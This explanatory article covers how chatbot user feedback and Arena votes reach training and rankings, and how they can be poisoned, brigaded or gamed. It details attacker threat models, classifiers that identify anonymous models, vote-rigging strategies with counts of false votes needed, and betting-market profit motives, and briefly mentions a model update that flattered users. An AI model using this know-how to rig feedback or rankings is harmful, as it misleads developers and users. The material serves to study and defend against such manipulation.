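# Poisoning, brigading and gaming of user feedback to AI chatbots

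## How user feedback reaches models and rankings

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Most chatbots put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and some websites show people two answers side by side and ask which is better. Companies use these ratings to train later versions of a model and to rank models. The raters are mostly unvetted members of the public, and some rate dishonestly, for example to promote a product or to teach the model a falsehood.

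A feedback channel is any route by which users' ratings, votes or corrections reach a model's training or ranking. The harm a dishonest rating can do depends on what happens to it along the way.

Developers train on public ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the signals the company uses to shape its models' behaviour. A second OpenAI post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), adds that the update the company had just withdrawn for flattering users included a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs data. Neither post gives the signal's weight or the number of ratings behind it, or describes any checks on who cast them. Meta has published more, and two of its papers make it possible to trace most of a rating's path from user to model.

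### What happens to a thumbs-up

When a user taps the button, the company stores the conversation so far, the response, and the rating. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the "Love" reaction in the Meta AI assistant, a heart that users add by pressing and holding a response. About 0.1% of the assistant's messages receive one. The researchers assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of history, the latest prompt, the response, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. They then raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%.

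Without that last step, a classifier could be right 99.9% of the time by predicting "no heart" for everything. But the step also gives hearts a hundred times their natural share of the data, whether or not they are sincere.

Han and colleagues used these examples to train a small language model to estimate the probability that a response would earn a heart. They first used its estimates to check new models before release. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average estimate on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts. They also used the estimates in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the chatbot writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring model rates them, and an update makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Hearts from one message in a thousand can therefore change how a chatbot responds to everyone.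 In this training, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Adding the heart score at a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts in a live test by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Taken too far, the training produced a chatbot that ended its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!".

Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial" but did no major filtering, because a light safety filter had made little difference. They left the adversarial examples in and relied on the separate safety score to limit bad behaviour. That is a reasonable response to users who reward unsafe answers, but it would do nothing about a group that put a heart on every favourable mention of one brand.

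In Meta's other pipeline, the public influences training less directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Logged conversations first pass through privacy and safety filters. Software then prunes prompts with similar meanings, and a last step balances the sample by language, conversation length and other properties, and limits each character to 3% of it. Trained annotators compare responses drawn from this material, and their judgments supply the main training signal.

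Users' reactions play a smaller part. Nie and colleagues trained classifiers to predict five of them but kept only two, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued chatting within ten minutes. They used these only to help choose training examples. In that process, a model writes several answers to a logged prompt, and the best one is added to the training set if its score clears a threshold. They limited the role of user signals because these stayed noisy even after extensive filtering, whereas they could control the quality of annotators' work. All the filters they describe examine conversations, not the people who rated them. Removing near-identical prompts would probably weaken a campaign that pasted one prompt thousands of times, but only as a side effect.

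Ratings can also matter when a company decides whether to release a model. OpenAI tries each candidate on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. False ratings at this stage can help a bad version get released, even though they don't train the model.

### Reward models, and two methods that do without them

A single thumb concerns one response. A great deal of training uses preference pairs instead: two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which was preferred. Developers usually turn these pairs into a reward model, a second model whose only job is to score responses. It reads the conversation and one response and produces a number, then does the same for the other response. In the version that Nie and colleagues give, training adjusts the reward model to reduce this quantity:

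loss = −log σ(score of preferred response − score of rejected response), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts a gap between scores into a probability. If the preferred response already scores 1 point higher, the reward model gives the rater's choice a probability of σ(1), or 73%. The loss is 0.31 and the correction is mild. If a dishonest rater swaps the label, the loss rises to 1.31 and the correction is 2.7 times as strong, in the wrong direction. One false label therefore offsets nearly three honest ones on that pair. The correction from a reversed label gets stronger as the preferred response's lead in score grows.

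After training, the reward model can score millions of responses that no human has seen, and those scores guide the chatbot's reinforcement learning. This makes a few thousand human labels useful, but it also spreads errors in those labels beyond the prompts where they began.

Other methods skip the reward model and apply the ratings to the chatbot itself. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, set out the two most relevant here. Both begin with a frozen copy of the chatbot and measure, for any response, how much more probable the version in training makes it than the frozen copy does. Call the logarithm of that ratio s. Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs:

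loss = −log σ(β × [s of preferred response − s of rejected response])

This is the reward-model formula again with s in place of the score, and β is a constant that the developer sets. Training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) needs no second response, so it suits thumbs:

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × [s − z])

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and z is a baseline that reflects how far the model as a whole has drifted from its frozen copy. A thumbs-up raises the probability of the response and a thumbs-down lowers it.

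An operator with a reward model can test it for odd preferences before using it to train the chatbot, and can combine it with other scores to dilute its influence, as Meta did. DPO and KTO have no reward model to inspect, so the first visible effect of a bad batch of feedback is a changed chatbot. It is unclear how many developers use either method on unvetted public ratings. Nie and colleagues used DPO, but on a small set of curated pairs and mainly to patch urgent safety and style problems.

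### What happens to a head-to-head vote

The best-known public ranking is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later went by LMArena. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the voting procedure, called a battle. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. The models' names appear only after the vote. Arena does not count votes cast while the names are visible, according to its *FAQ*.

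Some votes do not count towards the rankings. Chiang and colleagues searched for the names of models and companies and dropped conversations in which a model's identity had leaked. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a further filter from September 2025 that removes votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also requires a new model to have at least 1,000 votes before it can appear on the list.

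The votes that remain enter a Bradley–Terry fit. A Bradley–Terry score is a rating fitted to pairwise votes so that the gap between two scores gives the probability that one wins. On the usual leaderboard scale, which Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, also use, the formula for models with scores A and B is:

probability that the first model wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

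In November 2026 the top two entries were Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 and Gemini 4 Argon at 1,520. With a 7-point gap, the leader's expected win rate is 1/(1 + 10^(−7/400)), or about 51 of every 100 decisive battles against the runner-up. Even against the fifteenth model, at 1,493, it should win only about 55, so the order at the top depends on very slight majorities.

A program finds the scores that make the whole record of votes most probable. The mathematics is the same as for a reward model, but on a different scale, with a gap of 1 in the reward-model formula corresponding to about 174 leaderboard points. Until December 2023 the site used Elo ratings, as in chess, which change after every game and so give recent games more weight. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the group then running the site, explains that the site switched because it has the full history of battles and most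 models do not change over time. In the new fit, the order of votes makes no difference, and a tie counts as half a win and half a loss. False votes cast just before a product launch therefore get no extra weight for being recent, but any that escape the filters also lose no weight as they age.

The calculation also gives more weight to votes on pairings that the site seldom shows, to stop the choice of pairings from biasing the scores. Min and colleagues point out that a vote can change the scores of models that took no part in the battle. Suppose model C has played mostly against B. If B then loses to A, B's score falls a little, and C's score falls slightly too, because its past results came against an opponent that is now rated lower. An attacker can therefore help or hurt a model without voting in any of its battles.

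LMArena has released its ranking code as open source, along with some of the vote data, so outsiders can rerun parts of the calculation. OpenAI has released nothing comparable for its use of feedback in training. Arena's *How It Works* tells voters that the company passes some of their feedback to model developers to help them build better models, so a vote meant for the leaderboard may also end up as a training label.

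### Poisoning, brigading and gaming

Poisoning means putting false or strategically chosen data into a training set to change what the model learns, and one person can do it. Brigading is when many people or accounts coordinate their ratings to push an agreed result in a training set, a leaderboard or both. A coordinated campaign of a thousand accounts upvoting the same falsehood is brigading, and it also becomes poisoning once the ratings enter training.

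Gaming means raising a score by exploiting how it is calculated, without improving what it is supposed to measure. It does not require false votes. In April 2025 Meta entered LMArena's ranking with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had customised for human preference, and the votes for that version may all have been sincere. Willison (2025) reproduced LMArena's complaint that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

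Most bad ratings are given in good faith. People press the wrong button or approve a confident answer that is wrong, and careful people disagree. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of answers in a set, then tested a reward model before and after training. Its accuracy stayed at about 59 to 60% when measured against one annotator's label picked at random, but rose from 67% to about 71% on the pairs where all three agreed. If disagreement among trained annotators can hide a real improvement, a modest number of false votes on close pairs will be hard to tell from ordinary noise.

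Sincere raters can still be unrepresentative. In January 2024, 77% of Chatbot Arena's conversations were in English. Hearts on Meta AI are concentrated in companionable chats, recommendations and personal writing, and people often leave one as a way of saying goodbye. OpenAI's account of its 2025 problem describes no attacker, but says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Because these raters are sincere, the remedy is better sampling or weighting rather than a search for attackers.

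Planting web pages, such as false product reviews, for chatbots to retrieve and repeat is a separate problem because it doesn't involve the feedback channel. The defence belongs in the search system and its choice of sources.

Suppose a company makes its chatbot's answers much shorter, and annoyed subscribers agree on a public forum to give every short answer a thumbs-down until the old style returns. This is brigading, even if it is open and sincere, because they have coordinated to push an agreed result. Whether it is also poisoning depends on the individual ratings. A subscriber who gives a thumbs-down to an answer because it left out something she needed has given accurate feedback. If she does the same to a short answer that served her well, she has chosen the rating for its effect, and a model trained on it will learn to treat a good answer as a bad one. Both clicks look the same in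 the log, so the operator has to decide, partly as a matter of policy, how much a protest should count.

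## Who corrupts feedback, and what they can do

Security engineers use a threat model to describe an attacker's goal, access, knowledge and resources. Subscribers who downvote every short answer have ordinary accounts, a shared aim and no special knowledge of how the company trains its chatbot. A gambler with a thousand fake accounts and a copy of a leaderboard's code requires a different defence. A threat model can be as short as four sentences, but it has to be specific. "Bad actors may submit false feedback" is too vague to help an operator choose a defence.

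### Writing a threat model

An attacker's goal determines how many honest ratings they have to outweigh. Some attackers want to promote a model or a brand, or to demote a rival. Others want to implant one false claim, slant answers on a whole topic, or make the model worse in general.

Attackers need far fewer ratings to influence a model on one topic than to degrade it overall, because they compete only with the honest ratings on that topic. At Meta AI's rate of one heart per thousand messages, a topic that came up in 100,000 messages a month would get about 100 hearts from honest users. Fifty people leaving two hearts each could match that. They would then supply half the hearts on the topic, even though their poisoning rate (their share of the whole training set) would be tiny.

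An attacker's access limits what they can achieve. A user who can only rate answers has to wait for the chatbot to produce one they want to promote. A user who also writes the prompts can steer the chatbot towards the answer they want and then reward it, which is the attack that Hillel and colleagues studied. If a product lets users edit answers or submit corrections, and the company trains on them, an attacker can write the training text directly. Attackers can increase the effect of all these methods with Sybil accounts, which are many accounts that one party controls and presents as separate people.

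Leaderboards add another kind of access because companies can enter models. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used public Arena data to show that a company can raise its own model's ranking by entering copies of an unrelated one. This can work even if every vote is honest, but the copied model must usually lose to the company's model and beat that model's closest rival.

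Attackers can often learn what they need to know from the operator. LMArena's code and votes are public, so anyone can rehearse a campaign offline. It is harder to tell which anonymous model wrote an answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who can type any prompt, knows which models are on the site and can query each of them elsewhere. They collected sample answers from 22 models and trained a simple classifier on the words in them. For most models, it could tell the target's answers from the others' more than 95% of the time. LMArena also shows the models' names after each vote, which gives an attacker more labelled examples to learn from.

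Some methods require the attacker to know less. In Fleisig and colleagues' comparison, the most thorough voting strategy required the attacker to recognise every model, while a less demanding one required recognising only the model being promoted. In a third, the attacker didn't need to recognise any model, and instead asked questions in a language or subject where the favoured model excels, then voted honestly for the better answer.

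Someone trying to manipulate ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings knows much less, because OpenAI doesn't publish how much weight the ratings carry and there is no public score to show whether a campaign is working.

An attacker's resources include money, accounts, people and time. Huang and colleagues concede that a sufficiently rich attacker would be almost impossible to stop, because they could hire many real people to vote. A threat model should therefore state the attacker's budget, so that the operator can judge when an attack would stop being worthwhile.

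The developer of an assistant that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might describe one possible attacker as follows. A supplement company wants the assistant to name its product when users ask about sleep. It can write prompts and rate the answers from 200 accounts. It knows that the developer trains on ratings, but not when or how heavily they are weighted. It will spend a few thousand dollars a month and give up after half a year if nothing changes. With this description, the developer can watch answers about sleep and ask whether 200 accounts would be enough to change them.

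The table compares six kinds of attacker under the same four headings. The entries are judgements about what each attacker would plausibly want and have, because too little is documented about actual attacks to base them on evidence.

| Attacker | Usual goal | Access | Knowledge | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolls | Degrade the model or make it offensive | Prompts and ratings, mostly from their own accounts | Little, gained by trial and error | Many people, for a short time |
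| Sellers | Promote a brand or demote a rival | Prompts and ratings, some Sybil accounts | How chatbots answer questions about their products | A marketing budget |
| Political campaigns | Slant a topic or implant a claim about a candidate | Prompts and ratings from supporters' accounts | Mostly public information | Money and volunteers until election day |
| States | Slant a topic over the long term | Sybil accounts and hired contractors | Whatever specialists can find out | Large budgets and patience |
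| Model developers | Promote their own model on a leaderboard | Votes, prompts and the right to enter models | Everything about their own model | Skilled staff and computing power |
| Gamblers | Put one company ahead by a fixed hour | Votes, probably from Sybil accounts | Public code, scores and betting rules | Limited by what they can win |

### Trolls and model developers

The most famous case of the public corrupting a chatbot predates today's feedback channels and did not involve ratings. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn from conversation, and withdrew it within a day because users had led it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. Some of the worst posts were users' own words, which they had told Tay to repeat, so it is unclear how much Tay had learned. The case shows how quickly a crowd can gather to spoil a chatbot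 for fun.

Developers have a stronger and more lasting motive. Fleisig and colleagues note that rankings affect which models people use, which in turn affects developers' publicity, funding and revenue. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major lab uses Arena, and that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026.

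Developers are also the best equipped to cheat. A developer can log everything its model writes and check each anonymous answer against the log. It could also train the model to leave a hidden statistical mark in its text, or to respond in a peculiar way to a secret prompt. Huang and colleagues conclude that developers can vote for their own models far more easily than against a competitor's.

The documented cases, Meta's customised Llama 4 entry and developers' private testing of many versions before release, did not depend on false votes, however.

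### Betting on the rankings

In prediction markets, people buy shares that pay out, typically $1 each, if a stated event happens. Several of these markets pay out according to Arena's rankings, so people with no connection to an AI company can profit from changing the rankings.

Polymarket's betting market *Which company has best AI model end of June?* paid out on the company whose model ranked first on Arena's text leaderboard, without Arena's adjustment for writing style, at noon Eastern Time on 30 June 2026. If models tied on rank, the higher unrounded score won, and any remaining tie was settled by the alphabetical order of the companies' names. Before the market closed, 7,380 traders made about 127,000 transactions worth $5 million. The equivalent market for the end of the year, *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, settles under the same rules at noon on 31 December.

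Castle, a company that sells bot detection, explains when such a bet would pay for a campaign. Suppose a trader buys N shares at price p, each worth $1 if the bet succeeds, and then spends C on false votes that raise the chance of success to q. On average the trader makes:

profit = N × (q − p) − C

In Castle's example, a campaign raises the chance from 20% to 70%. At 20 cents each, 20,000 shares would cost $4,000 and be worth $14,000 on average, so the trader could spend up to $10,000 on the campaign before expecting to lose money. The campaign can be profitable without guaranteeing the result, and it needs fewer votes of its own if genuine votes have already brought two companies close together.

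The trading volume exaggerates how much a manipulator could win. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?* lists $29.0 million of trades for January 2026. Just over half of that was in shares on whether Meituan or Mistral would come first, and neither did. Shares on Google, which won, accounted for $1.7 million. Other markets are much smaller. Polymarket's *Best AI model on June 20?* had attracted 105 traders and $8,000. A manipulator also needs other people to sell shares at a low price, and heavy buying drives the price up.

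The effect of false votes also depends on how the bet is worded. Google had the top two models in November 2026, so false votes that swapped them would have changed the outcome of a bet on the best model but not of a bet on the best company.

A fixed settlement time helps the attacker, because the false votes need to last only until then. Castle describes a parallel from music streaming, where a bet paid out before the chart was corrected. In June 2026 a song by Malcolm Todd briefly topped Spotify's daily US chart, and the exchange Kalshi paid out on a bet that he would have a number one. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth. Buyers of the winning shares could have made around 20 times their stake. There is no public proof that anyone bought the streams to win the bet, and no evidence that Todd or his team were involved.

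A Reddit user claimed to have done the same on Arena, getting round the site's protections and betting on the result. Other users put the winnings at $10,000 or $15,000. LMArena disputed the account. According to commenters who quoted its reply, the company said that a Python script would not be enough, that attackers might not notice when it discarded their votes, and that it would publish a test showing that this kind of attack fails. The post was removed, reportedly at LMArena's request.

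Sceptics replied that the company had described its defences in general without saying that it had blocked these votes, even though the poster had given enough detail to identify them. Their objection is fair, but it does not show that the attack worked, because the poster could have won the bets by luck even if every false vote was discarded. LMArena could probably find out from its logs whether the attack worked, but the exchange does not contain enough evidence to tell.

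The poster also suspected that companies such as Google were doing the same thing, which a commenter speaking for Google flatly denied.

### Manipulating what chatbots retrieve

The attackers who plant web pages for chatbots to find are much the same as those who submit false ratings, and they have much the same goals. The evidence for planted pages is far better than the evidence for false ratings.

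Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that the moderators of a Reddit forum about biohacking had banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy, saying that companies selling these treatments had been covertly posting there so that chatbots would pick up the material. Later in June, Koebler covered research in which planting 13 words on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia could fairly consistently get AI agents to output spam.

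A state has paid for something similar on a larger scale. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* summarises a Guardian report on a website that posed as an American think tank and aimed to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments. The site published about a hundred reports in nine days, totalling more than half a million words. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute says that an advertising firm created the site and that the Israeli government paid the firm nearly $1 million through subcontracts. This is good evidence of intent and spending, but the summary gives no measure of whether any chatbot's answers changed.

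The Ballot Brief, a website about American elections, provides that measure, though there is no evidence of deceit. Its founder, Ben Torres Ezrick, used AI agents to compile profiles of thousands of candidates and hoped that chatbots would use them. For the Washington Post's *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, Duncan and Schaul (2026) asked chatbots from six companies for a voter guide, using an address in each of about 3,100 US counties. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%.

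The site merged two candidates named Robert Garcia into one. It also credited a senator with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated that mistake. Ezrick says he tries to be accurate, and he changed how the site works after the Post showed him its findings.

The site succeeded partly because it lacked competition. Ballotpedia, an established reference site with a staff of about 90, had been blocking ChatGPT because of faulty security settings. If one person can gain this much influence while trying to be accurate, a campaign willing to lie could probably gain as much.

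### Why so few attacks on ratings are known

Attacks on ratings may be rare. In a January 2025 note to Huang and colleagues' paper, Chatbot Arena said it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. Arena's later statement, *Our response*, defends the platform's integrity against criticism of how the company tests and samples models, but does not address false votes. Arena added a filter for anomalous voters later in 2025, which suggests the company had seen, or at least expected, votes it did not trust. Some of those voters may have been careless rather than hostile.

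The January 2025 note is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a site's operators can only know about the attacks they detect. Huang and colleagues found that an attacker could easily evade one of their own tests for malicious voters by consulting the public rankings when voting on other models.

Outsiders are even less able to find such attacks. Duncan and Schaul could measure the Ballot Brief's reach by asking chatbots thousands of questions and counting the citations. But nobody outside a company can look up who pressed thumbs-up, or trace a change in a chatbot's answers to a group of raters. Researchers don't supply real examples either, because they avoid attacking real systems. Huang and colleagues worked in simulation, and Fleisig and colleagues left the live rankings alone for ethical reasons. There would therefore be few public reports of attacks on ratings even if such attacks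 were as common as planted web pages.

Some companies may know of attacks and keep quiet. Arena sells evaluations, so it could lose customers if it admitted that someone had rigged its rankings. A chatbot maker that described a successful campaign would give others the idea. But these motives are not evidence that any company has hidden an attack, and the only public dispute of this kind, over the Reddit post, is unresolved.

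For sellers, campaigns and states, the most convincing explanation is that retrieval is an easier target than ratings. They can publish a page, ask a chatbot about it and see whether it worked. The same page can reach several companies' chatbots at once, as the Ballot Brief did. Someone who submits false ratings has to wait for the next round of training at a single company, and may never learn whether the ratings counted. But the effects of false ratings may last longer. ChatGPT's citations of the Ballot Brief fell to 4% soon after the Post shared its results with OpenAI, but a company cannot remove a learned preference just by changing its sources.

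Developers and gamblers who want to change a model's rank have to do it through votes, because planting a web page doesn't affect the rank. So the lack of known attacks by them can't be explained by retrieval being an easier target. They can also see on the public leaderboard whether they are succeeding. Either few have tried, or Arena's defences have stopped them, or some have succeeded unnoticed. The public evidence doesn't show which, so a leaderboard's operator should not take the absence of known cases as a sign of safety.

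## How many false votes move a public leaderboard

Estimates of how many false votes it takes to move a leaderboard come from simulations. Two studies, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* and one by Min and colleagues, each added false votes to about 1.7 million real votes on 129 Chatbot Arena models and recalculated the rankings. People who ran Chatbot Arena co-wrote the first study and supplied its simulation software, so its recalculated rankings should be close to what the site would have shown. Both studies' main results assume that the site counts every false vote, so they show how many false votes an attack would need if the site's defences caught none of them.

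### Recognising an anonymous model

To rig a vote, an attacker works out which anonymous model wrote an answer, then votes for or against that model regardless of the answer's quality.

The simplest way to identify a model is to ask it. Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that asking "Who are you?" revealed the name or maker of some models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than 90% of the time, but never worked on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The answers usually included only a family name such as "Llama", which doesn't identify the version. Arena also filters out votes from conversations like these, so an attacker would do better to recognise the model by its style.

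To test this, the researchers collected 50 answers to each prompt from the target model and 50 from other models, and counted how often each word appeared in each answer. They used 80% of the answers to fit a logistic regression, a formula that turned the word counts into a probability that the target had written the answer, and tested it on the rest. Guessing would have been right half the time. In a comparison of seven models on English prompts, the regression was right 92% to 96% of the time. A regression that used only the total number of words in each answer was right 67% to 78% of the time. With the best prompts, such as those about mathematics or in languages such as Chinese, accuracy passed 95% for most of the 22 models the researchers tested.

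Each of these classifiers works for only one prompt, so an attacker would have to repeat that prompt or train more classifiers. Min and colleagues built a more general one by training a small language model on the answers of 25 chatbots to 4,000 prompts. On new prompts, its top prediction was right about 79% of the time. On Arena itself, it recognised between 22 and 30 of every 30 answers that three models gave to new prompts.

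### Votes and battles

In the simulations by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, the attacker recognised the target with 95% accuracy and voted only when it seemed to be present. The researchers recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 battles. The table shows how many false votes several moves in the ranking required, and how many battles the attacker had to take part in to cast them.

| Change in the target's rank | False votes | Battles |
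|---|---|---|
| First to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

The battles far outnumber the votes because the attacker can't choose which models appear. Each battle uses two of the 129 models. If the site picks them evenly, a given model appears in 2/129 of battles, or about one in 65. Casting 3,127 votes on one model would therefore take about 202,000 battles, close to the simulated figure. A newly released model takes fewer battles because the site shows new models more often.

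The number of places a model gains is a poor guide to how many false votes it needs. About 2,000 of the 3,127 votes in the climb from fifth to first were used to get from fourth to third, presumably because the gap in scores was wider there. Models near the bottom needed on average only 30% as many false votes as the top models to rise a few places, partly because they had fewer honest votes.

An attacker can succeed with imperfect recognition. To lift the lowest-ranked model by 50 places, an attacker with perfect recognition needed 1,246 votes and 80,000 battles. At 90% accuracy, the totals rose only to 1,383 votes and 100,000 battles.

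However, a real attacker would probably cast more votes than these counts suggest. The classifier was 95% accurate in a test where half the answers came from the target, but on the site the target is absent from more than 98% of battles. If the classifier wrongly identified the target in 5% of those, the 206,000 battles would produce about 10,000 false alarms, compared with some 3,000 real appearances. The published totals are too low to include votes on that many false alarms. Those votes would be spread across other models and would mostly cancel out, but the site would record about four times as many votes from the attacker. A careful attacker could vote only when the classifier was nearly certain, but would then miss some real appearances.

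### A rough estimate for any model

An operator can estimate the number of false votes needed without running a simulation. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a model that leads another by ten points should win 1/(1 + 10^(−10/400)), or 51.4%, of their decisive battles. A model that has been winning half its battles would therefore need to raise its win rate by about 1.4 percentage points to gain ten points.

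Suppose the model has 20,000 votes and has won 10,000. Adding x false wins gives it 10,000 + x wins out of 20,000 + x votes. Setting that share equal to 51.4% gives x ≈ 600. More generally, for a model with n votes whose win rate has to rise from p to q:

extra wins needed = n × (q − p) / (1 − q)

The estimate assumes that all the model's opponents are equally strong, and it leaves out ties and the extra weight that Arena gives to rare pairings. It also depends on how often the model already wins. A model that wins 70% of its battles would need about 830 false wins to gain ten points, because a win raises the score less when the model was already likely to win.

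The number of false votes needed to move a model's score depends mostly on how many votes the model already has, and a new model can reach first place with few. In a recent table from Arena, the leader had 1,526 points from 4,273 votes, and the runner-up had 1,522 points from 20,779 votes. By the same method, raising the runner-up by four points would take about 240 false wins, but lowering the leader by four points would take only about 50 false losses. If the leader wins 70% of its honest battles, about 30 false losses would be enough, because an unexpected loss lowers its score more.

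Both of those models belong to Google. To change which company ranks first, a bettor would have to lift another company's model above both. The closest was a Meta model with 1,511 points from 12,696 votes. Closing the 15-point gap would take about 570 false wins if the model normally wins half its battles, or about 800 if it normally wins 70%. These figures include only votes that pass Arena's filters, so the attacker might have to cast many more.

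Random variation in honest votes can produce changes of the same size. Arena gave a margin of error of plus or minus 10 points for the leader's score and 5 for the runner-up's. It also listed a range of plausible ranks for each model, which was first to third for both of the top two. If a few dozen false votes swapped the top two, that would barely mislead a reader who used those ranges. But the same votes could decide the payout in a market based on the exact order at noon, regardless of the margins of error.

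### Voting on every battle

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears skips more than 98% of the battles. Min and colleagues found that the attacker can use those battles too, because a vote between two other models can also change the target's score.

In the simulation, the attacker first identifies both models in a battle. A program then calculates how the scores would change if the attacker voted for the first model, voted for the second, declared a tie or didn't vote. It picks the option that most improves the target's score relative to the model one place above it. The full method requires the record of past votes, but a simpler version that uses only the public scores worked almost as well.

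With 20,000 false votes and every model identified correctly, this strategy raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with about four for voting only for the target. However, Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote, even if the attacker abstains. The target would appear in about 310 of the 20,000 battles, so an attacker who voted only in those would gain fewer places but leave about 310 votes in the site's records, rather than up to 20,000. The choice therefore depends on whether the attacker cares more about saving time or avoiding notice.

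The researchers then made the attack harder in several ways, changing one condition at a time. For comparison, the target-only column below shows the results when the attacker votes only in battles that include the target model. A range in a cell means that the two versions of the all-battles strategy had different results.

| Condition | Places gained by voting only for the target | Places gained by using every battle |
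|---|---|---|
| Every model identified | 5 | 10 |
| Models not identified in half the battles | 2 | 4 to 6 |
| Target appears half as often as expected | 3 | 8 |
| Target never appears | 0 | 5 to 6 |
| Honest users add 100,000 votes at the same time | 4 | 8 to 10 |

Keeping a model out of new battles would therefore not protect its rank. Even when honest votes arriving during the attack outnumbered false ones five to one, the target lost at most a couple of the places it would otherwise have gained. Honest voters spread their votes over the whole leaderboard and mostly confirm the scores that models already have.

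The attack was much less effective near the top of the leaderboard. The ten-place gain is an average for six older or smaller models, which began at about 92nd of 129. Min and colleagues also tried 22 other models, including several leaders. Voting in every battle raised these models by only about two places on average, and voting only in battles that included the target model raised them by about one. GPT-4o-mini stayed in fourth place under every strategy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from fifth to fourth when the attacker voted in every battle, which roughly agrees with the other team's simulation, where the same move took 18,000 battles.

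Min and colleagues also say that "hundreds of" new votes can improve a ranking. That may be true where scores are close together, but the smallest campaign in their table of results by size used 5,000 votes and raised the target model five places. With 50,000 votes, the model rose 21 or 22 places when the attacker used every battle, and 12 or 13 when the attacker voted only in battles that included it.

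The test closest to a real attack combined several difficulties on a smaller leaderboard, with 25 models and about 23,000 honest votes. The attacker had to identify the models with the trained classifier. The two versions of the all-battles strategy raised the target model by about five and three places on average, and both beat a target-only attacker who recognised the target every time. However, this leaderboard was far easier to move than the full one because it had so few honest votes.

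### Why removing two votes can change the leader

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIT and IBM, makes leaderboards look far more fragile. Removing two of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, or 0.003%, swapped the top two models.

The researchers estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, because checking every possible pair of votes would have taken about 1.65 billion recalculations. They then removed the votes that contributed most and recalculated the scores exactly, so every change they report is real, though the method can miss others.

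Both decisive votes were upsets, in which one of the two leading versions of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Improbable results have the most influence on the fitted scores, just as reversed labels do on a reward model, so a loss to a much weaker model can lower a leader's score more than several losses to close rivals. There is no sign that either voter was dishonest. They may have preferred the weaker model's answer or clicked the wrong button.

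Other rankings were less sensitive, but most still depended on few votes. Removing 28 of 29,845 votes (0.09%) changed the leader in Vision Arena, which compares answers about images. In Search Arena, which tests models that search the web, changing the leader required removing 61 of 24,469 votes (0.25%). MT-bench was the most robust, requiring the removal of 92 of 3,355 votes (2.74%). Huang, Shen and colleagues attribute this to its expert judges and its 80 carefully chosen questions. MT-bench also had only six models, which may have been further apart in quality. Using an AI judge in place of people did not make rankings consistently more robust.

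This doesn't mean that an attacker could take the top of a leaderboard with two votes. The researchers chose which two votes to remove after seeing all 57,477, whereas an attacker can't delete other people's votes and can only add votes on whatever battles the site provides. Above all, the result shows that the top two models were almost level, and two votes would not have put the tenth model first.

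Removing votes is closer to a real attack when the attacker wants to demote a leader. If removing two surprising losses can put a model first, adding a couple of similar losses to its near-equal rival should have roughly the same effect. The attacker would have to get the rival matched against a much weaker model, recognise both, and get the votes past the filters. That is difficult, but a much smaller task than promoting a model from fifth place.

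Operators can use the removal test to find which places in a ranking depend on a few votes, and to identify those votes so that someone can read the conversations. On about 50,000 votes, the test took less than three minutes on a personal computer. If two votes can decide first place, an operator who discards suspicious votes may change the leader by accident, so it is safer to set the rules for discarding votes before seeing how they affect the ranking.

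### How far the results apply to Arena now

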